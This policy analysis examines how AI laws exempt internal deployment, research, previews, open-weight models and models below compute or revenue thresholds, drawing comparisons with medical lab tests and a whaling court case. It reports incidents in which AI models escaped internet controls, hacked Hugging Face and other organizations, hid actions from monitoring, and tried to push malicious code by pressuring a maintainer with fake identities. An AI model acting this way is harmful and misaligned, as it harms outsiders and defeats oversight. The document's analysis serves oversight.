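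### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the main cause was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and their actions did not match the goals of their assigned tasks.

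The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before anyone outside the company has access to it. It is weaker evidence about internal deployment in the strict sense, because the models were taking a test rather than doing the company's work. A law that covered internal deployment but exempted testing might not have applied to it. Similarly, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

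The public learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

Two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. Developers would also have to report certain events, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only those that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exemption makes sense for a test that stays contained, since testers try to provoke bad behavior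 and would otherwise have to report every success. But a developer could argue that it also covers a test that breaks into another company's systems. The drafters may not have considered that case, because the draft was dated three days before Hugging Face's disclosure.

OpenAI made larger changes than the law required. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters when they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. In August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning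 run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

OpenAI also paused because it had found that an unreleased model called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The pause was narrower than the framework's promise to halt further development might suggest, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest security rules. At the time, however, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about the model. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

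OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to any use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

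OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. That is substantial for a company short of computing power, but far from prohibitive. A developer can therefore save money by monitoring less, and an exemption for internal use allows it to do so without telling the public.

OpenAI has since argued for duties that begin even earlier. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. When each stage has some protection of its own, the exact date when an experiment becomes deployment matters less.

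### Medical tests that never left the laboratory

The United States has long had a similar exception in medicine. A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Companies often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling test kits to other laboratories. Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, but the agency chose not to enforce most requirements against laboratories' own tests. At the time, these tests were mostly simple, and hospitals used them in small numbers for local patients.

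The exception stayed in place even as large commercial laboratories began to offer complex genetic and cancer tests to patients across the country, who mailed in samples or gave blood at a local clinic. Two companies could therefore offer tests for the same disease under very different rules, depending on whether they shipped test kits to laboratories or had patients' samples shipped to them.

Theranos, which claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger, used this route for most of its tests. It processed samples in its own laboratories, so it could offer the tests without first showing the FDA that they worked. In 2016 it voided two years of results from its own machines. Theranos is an imperfect example because a jury later convicted its founder of defrauding investors, and a company willing to deceive investors might have deceived the FDA too. Still, a review before the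 tests reached patients would have let the agency ask for evidence.

In November 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of laboratory-developed tests that it said had harmed or might have harmed patients. One was a screening test for ovarian cancer whose false alarms could lead women to have healthy ovaries removed. The case studies show that serious errors occurred under the exception, but the agency selected the cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors were. They also don't show how many of the errors FDA review would have caught. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which represents laboratory professionals, published a rebuttal that disputed many of the examples.

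Laboratories had serious arguments for the exception. They can develop tests for rare diseases that no manufacturer would find profitable, and can update a test quickly when new research appears. Their best evidence came from the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government's own test was faulty and emergency rules required laboratories to get FDA authorization for theirs, which delayed testing until the agency relaxed the requirement at the end of February 2020. Laboratories also pointed out that a 1988 law already requires them to hold a certificate, undergo inspections and show that they can perform tests accurately.

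The FDA proposed ending the exception in 2014 but dropped the proposal two years later. In May 2024 it issued a final rule that would have phased out the exception over four years, while leaving most existing tests exempt from advance review. Laboratory groups sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The FDA had treated the exception as one it could withdraw for almost fifty years, but the court held that it lacked that power because Congress had given it authority over devices, and a laboratory's testing is a professional service.

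A similar problem could arise in AI if legislators leave internal use to a regulator's discretion, or cover it only in vague wording, and companies come to depend on the result. An explicit statute would strengthen the regulator's position. California's and New York's laws at least mention internal use, so a company there could not easily argue that the subject is outside the state's power.

The comparison fails in other ways. A laboratory-developed test stays in the building, but the laboratory sells the results to patients. This is more like offering a chatbot over the internet while keeping the model on the company's own servers. The state AI laws already treat that as deployment, so the AI exception for purely internal use is narrower. The possible victims also differ. A faulty medical test usually injures the patients who take it, whereas Hugging Face had no part in the AI tests that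 led to the break-in.

Laboratories also faced outside inspection throughout. After a former Theranos employee complained to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, the agency's inspectors visited the company's California laboratory and found problems serious enough to endanger patients. An employee of an AI company in California could make a similar complaint, but SB 53 does not provide state inspectors to investigate it.

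## Exemptions for research, testing and previews

The line between testing a model and using it matters even more where a law exempts research altogether. Such exemptions are useful because researchers sometimes have to build things that nobody should sell, such as a deliberately biased hiring tool for training auditors. But research and product development can look identical from the outside, and the same team may do both.

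### Two research provisions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption has no time limit. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, including work on a commercial product, but only until the developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service.

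Suppose a company's researchers build a system that ranks job applications, which is a high-risk use under the act. If they build and use it only to study bias in hiring, Article 2(6) could exempt it permanently. If the company plans to sell the system, Article 2(8) exempts the work until the company releases the system or its own recruiters start relying on it. Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. To try the system on real applicants, the company would need to either follow the act's rules for such tests, which include writing a plan, or work within a supervised scheme called a regulatory sandbox.

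Companies can use both provisions, because Article 2(6) specifies a purpose, not a type of institution. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads Article 2(6) narrowly, because the words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that a developer must have made the model for science and must use it for nothing else. On this reading, a company could not exempt its main commercial model just because some staff run experiments with it. One of the act's recitals supports this reading by keeping other systems within the act even when people use them for research.

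The same recital distinguishes "product-oriented" research from scientific research, but the act defines neither. Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product research includes work to improve a manufacturing process, even in a full-scale plant. By analogy, a company that ran thousands of automated experiments to improve its next commercial model would be doing product research and have only the temporary exemption.

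A court could instead borrow from EU data protection law. Pistillo notes that one of that law's recitals counts technological development, applied research and privately funded research as scientific. The AI act is also unclear about a system built solely for science around a general-purpose model that the company also sells. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", the system might be exempt even if the model inside it is not. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on the research exemptions, and that the Commission planned to develop guidelines on the act during 2026.

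### Exempting by audience or by institution

China and New York base their exemptions on facts that are easier to check than a developer's purpose. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. They don't have to show that their work is scientific, so the exclusion also covers ordinary business use. Officials can usually tell whether a public service exists, but the measures don't cover a dangerous model that stays inside a company, although other Chinese laws may.

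The exemption for academic research in New York's RAISE Act depends on the institution, so a company can't qualify by calling its own work academic. The exemption matters little for now, because few if any universities can afford to train a model large enough for the act to cover. But some universities have revenues above the act's threshold for large developers, so without the exemption, one that did train such a model might face the same duties as a large AI company. The act is less clear about joint projects, because it exempts the university but doesn't mention corporate partners. A corporate partner could still try to leave the training, and the legal responsibility for it, to the university.

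### Too wide and too narrow

Critics make opposite complaints about the European text. Yew and colleagues worry that companies will relabel commercial work as research, a form of the avoision described earlier. A company could claim the exemption and publish nothing, or publish results without the code needed to reproduce them. Some scholars argue that this would be unfair given the EU's support for open science, but the exemption does not require publication. A company could also use exempt research to collect patents and hire scarce researchers, then start selling once its competitors had fallen behind.

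That last strategy would hurt competition more than safety, because the product would have to comply once it went on sale. Yew and colleagues point out that datasets restricted to research have already ended up in commercial use, sometimes on purpose, which matters more for safety. Courts can refuse to accept commercial work as research, however. US patent law has an exemption for experimental use, and several defendants failed when they invoked it for work that served their business.

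Academic researchers complain that they could lose the exemption by following their field's publication norms. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) notes that Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service but does not mention placing it on the market. Major AI conferences encourage researchers to publish code and models with their papers, usually on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Under the act, a developer can place a model on the market without charging for it, so offering a free download could end the exemption.

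In the hiring example, a university team that posted its system online might have to manage the system's risks throughout its lifetime, document its data and design choices, and provide backup plans for failures. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million. The act's open-source exemption would not apply, because it excludes high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, so the complaint mostly concerns what could happen later.

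Wernick and Meding consider several objections, the most serious of which concerns the word "commercial". The act defines making something available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a scientist who uploads a model with a paper doesn't seem to be running a business. Under EU guidance on product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. Wernick and Meding reply that the act also protects fundamental rights and applies to public bodies, which suggests a broader meaning. A court could reasonably side with either view. They also concede that regulators are unlikely to make research organizations a priority. They mainly fear that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from publishing, and they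 compare this to the difficulties that EU data protection law caused for medical research. Their estimate of a more than 50% probability that the act will affect research is a judgment based on that comparison.

Both complaints can be correct. A regulator can observe a public upload much more easily than a developer's purpose. So a company that keeps its research secret may keep the exemption longer than a university that shares its work, even though outsiders can check only the university's research. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to say when academic publication triggers the act's duties and whether a license can limit a published model to research. They add that companies should not be able to use these accommodations to avoid their own duties.

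### The "experimental" label

AI companies have sometimes treated a new model as exempt from their own publication commitments by calling it a preview or an experiment. They can do this even if their policies contain no such exemption. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, as "experimental". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Paying subscribers got access first, and within days Google offered the model free to all users of its Gemini app.

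Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and it had joined the safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024. In early April 2025, Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because Google considered the release experimental. Google used such releases, she said, to collect feedback and improve a model before its full launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

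The card appeared on April 16, about three weeks after the release. Outside experts complained that it was late, lacked detail and did not mention Google's safety framework. Google published a longer technical report in June, when it made the model generally available. In an August open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them.

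There is a fair case for early releases, because real users find failures that a developer's own testers miss. The model may also change so much before the final launch that a detailed report would soon be out of date. However, Google said it had already done the safety tests, and users faced the same risks whatever it called the model. Waiting for feedback could justify marking a model card as provisional, but it is hard to see why it would justify publishing none.

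Google has since changed its practice, at least for major models. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks. Calling a model a preview is also less likely to exempt it from legal requirements now. China's measures apply to any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, and the EU's definition of placing a model on the market does not depend on whether the developer considers it finished. California's law is more permissive because it makes an exception for sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that released a model to millions of people "for feedback" could try to invoke this exception, but it would struggle to show that evaluation was the main purpose if it also charged for subscriptions.

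### Whaling for science

A dispute over whaling shows how a court can examine a claim about purpose. The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets a member government issue permits to its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and the conditions, and killing whales under a permit is exempt from the convention's other rules. Members must send proposed permits for review to scientists at the International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty, but the scientists cannot block a permit.

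In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan began a research program in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed more than 6,700 minke whales there over the next 18 years. In 2005 it started a second program, JARPA II, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The meat went on sale in Japan. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010.

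The court ruled against Japan in March 2014 by twelve votes to four. It asked whether JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to the program's stated objectives, which a government's own opinion could not settle. The court accepted that the program could broadly be described as scientific research and that selling the meat did not in itself make the permits unlawful. It did not try to define science or establish Japanese officials' motives.

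Several facts counted against Japan:

- The minke target was about twice that of the first program, although the two programs had similar aims.
- By Japan's own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to produce the information it wanted.
- Japan had given little attention to methods that did not kill whales.
- The fleet caught far fewer whales than planned in most years and no humpbacks at all, but Japan did not revise the program's objectives or targets.
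- By the time of the case, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the program's objectives.

Together, the facts showed that a scientist starting from the stated questions would have had little reason to design this program, although no single fact proved that it was commercial whaling under another name.

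This test suits AI research exemptions because it avoids arguments about motive. A regulator could ask why a research project needs so many users or so much computing power, whether a less dangerous method would answer the same question, and whether the developer changed its plans when results came in. The stated purpose of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release was feedback, but it went to everyone with the app, far more people than most feedback exercises need.

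However, the court could compare Japan's targets with its objectives only because Japan had to write a research plan and submit it for review. Article 2(6) of the AI Act requires no such plan. Without one, a company could describe its objectives afterwards to match what it had done.

The ruling also came late, nine years after JARPA II began. Japan canceled the next season's Antarctic hunt and then designed a new program with a target of 333 minke whales a year. A panel of experts convened by the whaling commission said that Japan had not shown the need to kill whales for this research. But in October 2015 Japan stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine wildlife, and in December it resumed the hunt. It left the convention in 2019, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The court's test reduced the catch, but it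 could not constrain a government that was free to reject the court's authority and leave the treaty. A company can't escape a law in this way unless it stops doing business where the law applies.

### Diagnostic products for "research use only"

Medical regulators had the same problem with an exemption that depends on a label. In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a diagnostic product still in the research phase without the usual review if it labels the product "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Clinical laboratories bought such products anyway and used them to test patients.

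In 2011 the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling these products to laboratories they knew were using them on patients. Manufacturers and laboratories objected, partly because some patients depended on tests for which no approved product existed. The FDA dropped the proposal from its final guidance in 2013 and said it would instead consider all the circumstances of a sale, including whether the manufacturer advertised the product for clinical use or helped laboratories use it clinically. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the label if its own conduct contradicts it. But manufacturers have little reason to ask customers how they intend to use the product, so a laboratory can keep buying it for clinical use if it doesn't disclose its plans.

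### A safety test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its work is a harder case than JARPA II or the Gemini release because nobody doubts that it is real research.

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains two choices that made the test more realistic and more dangerous. Staff gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Staff also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, because the filters would have kept the test from showing the models' full abilities. Both choices were common in such tests.

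The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it. No system was monitoring the test itself, so the activity went unnoticed for three days, until UK AISI's security team spotted it on July 28 through general monitoring of network traffic.

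Under the whaling court's test, which considers purpose and design separately, the institute's purpose was sound but its design was broader than the purpose required. An agent that needs to download tools does not need to be able to write to strangers. Imitating a human attacker is a better reason for open access, since real attackers do deceive people, but a tester can simulate the victims too. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had also misconfigured some runs, so that the task falsely appeared to the agent to be unsolvable within the intended limits, and it had not told agents to leave outsiders alone.

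A well-trained model may not hold back even when it realizes that real people are involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

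A test can also reach outsiders through accidental internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not find one of these incidents, from January 2026, until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant ones. Any exemption that lets testers skip reporting therefore has the further weakness that testers may not know what there is to report.

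None of this makes a good case for banning such tests, since the institute's exercise revealed behavior that the public had reason to know about. It does support conditions on how testers run them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. Staff must now justify it, so the standing exemption has become something closer to a waiver. The institute also added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and began checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October.

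## Exemptions for open-weight models, small developers and models below a threshold

Unlike research exemptions, which depend on how someone uses a model, these exemptions depend on whether anyone can download the model, how much computing went into training it, or how much its developer earns. These facts don't measure how dangerous the model is. A free model from a company with no income can help an attacker as much as an expensive one from a rich company.

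### Open models in the EU AI Act

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. If it also has an open-source license, users may change and share it. The EU AI Act has one exemption for systems released under such a license and a narrower one for general-purpose models.

The exemption for systems is in Article 2(12). According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, it frees openly licensed AI systems from the act, but it excludes high-risk systems that someone places on the market or puts into service. It also excludes systems under Article 5, which bans practices such as social scoring, and Article 50, which sets transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. For example, the exemption covers a free tool for sorting holiday photos but not one for ranking job applicants. A law firm's guide,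 Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". It also removes few duties, because the act imposes few on the systems that qualify.

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts developers of qualifying open models from writing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Article 54 also exempts such developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Every developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its model's training data.

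The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the AI Act exempts open-weight models from some duties but not others. Publishing a model's weights, design and instructions already makes it fairly transparent, so the act lifts duties whose purpose is transparency. Publication doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright still apply.

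Neither exemption frees the developer of a model with systemic risk from the extra duties that apply to such models. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that transparency and an open license are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model. Although anyone can inspect published weights, it's possible that nobody has tested them for dangerous abilities. The developer must therefore notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Some of these duties suit open models poorly, because protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer. Developers have to do most of the useful safety work on an open model before they release it.

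### Which models count as open

The Commission's guidelines rule out some of the open-washing that Yew and colleagues warned about. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, a license doesn't qualify for the exemption if it limits users to research, bans redistribution, or requires a separate license once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under a license that set such a limit at 700 million monthly users. The license also gave no rights to the models to people and companies based in the EU. It would not qualify for the exemption, although Meta has long described its Llama models as open source.

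The developer can't make money from access to the model either. It loses the exemption if it charges commercial users but not academics, or if people can use the model only on the developer's own website and that site shows paid advertisements. It can still sell optional support or a premium version. The license can also restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate.

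To grant the exemption, the act requires a company to release the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, but not the training data or the code that produced the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, set a stricter standard for AI in 2024 that includes the training code and detailed information about the data. A company can therefore qualify under the act even if outsiders can't reproduce its model or see everything that went into it.

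### The White House testing framework

The US federal government exempted open models from a pre-release test. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause that bars reading the order as creating "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

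On August 4, officials described the resulting framework to AI companies. According to sources cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The government has 30 days to review a closed model before release. During that time, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

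Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the tests concern cybersecurity and hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, but Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. Although the review is voluntary, industry executives said it would be risky to skip it, particularly if a safety problem appeared later. The exemption therefore has some value to a company, even though refusing the review would carry no legal penalty.

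Chinese open models are also outside the framework, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026). These models worry Washington most, according to Fortune (2026). But a scheme based on cooperation was unlikely to reach them. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

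The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they might extend the reviews to open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Such a rule would depend on what a model can do rather than how its developer releases it. Outsiders could not check the wording because the White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

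### Whether openness justifies lighter rules

Open weights allow research that can't be done through a company's website. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models, some with only half a billion parameters, on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical answers. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Because the researchers had the weights, they could examine what had changed inside the models. Such research is a good reason to want open models, but a weaker reason to exempt the most capable ones from testing, since small models were enough for this experiment.

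Open models also give customers an alternative to the largest companies. PYMNTS reports that banks, retailers and software companies like them because they can run a model privately and control its cost, data and behavior. Fortune notes that the White House exemption could help companies catch up with the leaders by reducing regulatory obstacles. The exemption may have been intended partly to support American developers. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more homegrown open models after recent attention to Chinese ones. Semafor reports that in July the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem".

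A third argument is that nobody operates an open model centrally. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts and correct a fault for every user at once, but the developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically "would create paperwork without producing equal protection".

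That argument works for duties that begin after release, such as monitoring users, but it works badly for tests before release, because one company controls the model only until then. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it. Microsoft researchers tried to withdraw an open model, WizardLM-2, in April 2024 after they realized they had skipped a required test for toxic output, but other people had already copied it, and they put it back online.

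Users can also remove a model's restrictions. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Perplexity reported that the model kept its reasoning ability. Many people would welcome that change, but someone could use similar methods to remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. A dangerous release can also affect closed models, because some companies judge their own safeguards against what competitors have already made available.

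A review before release can be informative even if users can strip a model's safeguards afterward, because the tester can strip them first. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks, to estimate what an attacker could achieve. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold, and added little to the biological abilities of existing open models. These results gave OpenAI a reason to release gpt-oss that it could not have had without the test.

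Developers may also be able to build safeguards that are harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or fragments, of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Because the filtering has to happen during training, governments have a reason to set their requirements early.

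A government can at least test foreign open models after release without anyone's permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that, under a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The comparison included an American open-weight model, so openness alone can't explain the gap. Such a test can warn the public, but it comes too late to delay the release.

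### Thresholds for computing and revenue

Legislators can also exempt models that fall below a numerical threshold. Unlike the three state laws, the EU act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models, and its compute threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of theirs. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore bring its developer extra duties in the EU but fall outside all three state laws.

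| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | About 10^23 operations, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Notification, risk assessment and security |
| EU AI Act, modified model | Modification uses more than a third of the original training computing | The modifier takes on a developer's duties |
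| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Basic transparency duties |
| California, New York and Illinois, large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million as well | A published safety framework and further duties, including audits in Illinois |

The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but the measure has practical advantages. Developers plan their compute before training starts and can usually estimate the total, so the Commission can require them to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Testing the finished model would happen later and cost small developers more.

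The EU allows exceptions to its threshold in both directions. A developer above it can argue that its model is exceptionally weak for the amount of computing used to train it. The developer must provide the evidence and keeps all its duties while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but this depends on the Commission noticing the model.

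A developer may estimate a model's compute by any method that it judges accurate to within 30%. A model estimated to be below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations, could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it.

Revenue is easier to audit but is an even weaker measure of danger. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, California would require a basic report on release, but no safety framework until the year after the company's revenue passed $500 million. The revenue threshold protects startups with little money from costs they can't afford, but it also exempts companies with billions of dollars and few sales from the framework requirement. According to Ziosi and her co-authors, deciding which companies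 should be subject to such policies is one of the choices California makes at the start of implementation.

### A model just outside the line

Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and counts as a systemic-risk model under EU law. The startup fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, using 9 × 10^24 operations. That is 30% of the original compute, just under the one-third threshold in the Commission's indicative test. Under that test, the startup has not become the developer of a new model and has no duty to assess how its changes affect the risk, and the original developer may not know about those changes.

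If the startup could not find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines would instead set the threshold at one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the same fine-tuning would be well over it. A modifier can therefore gain an exemption by learning the original figure, even though this does not make its model safer.

The one-third rule exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary tasks, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now. But a little training can change a model a great deal. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open model on 1,000 worked solutions, most of them to math and science problems. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips and, by a rough calculation, used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train the original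 model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

The threshold is only indicative, and the test is whether a change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore act against someone who used little compute to remove a dangerous model's safeguards, though a modifier who checked only the threshold would not expect this.

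California's definition, by contrast, adds the computing power used in the original training to that used in any later fine-tuning by a developer, and sets no minimum for the fine-tuning. Read literally, this means that someone who slightly adjusts a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could count as a frontier developer, even if the adjustment makes the model safer.

### How distillation and run-time computing weaken thresholds

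In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning written out. The small model learns to produce similar answers and can acquire abilities that would have cost much more to develop from scratch. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it reported that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%.

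The EU guidelines count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. They don't count the computing used to train the parent model that generated it. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 operations to train a small model and 4 × 10^24 to generate private data from a parent model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The small model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold above which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk. If the developer published the generated data, the total could fall to 7 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

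If the parent counted in full, a tiny model distilled from a large one only to summarize emails could be subject to the same rules as the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators first passed in June 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That would have excluded the email tool while catching more serious efforts, but as computing becomes cheaper, the same work could fall below the threshold.

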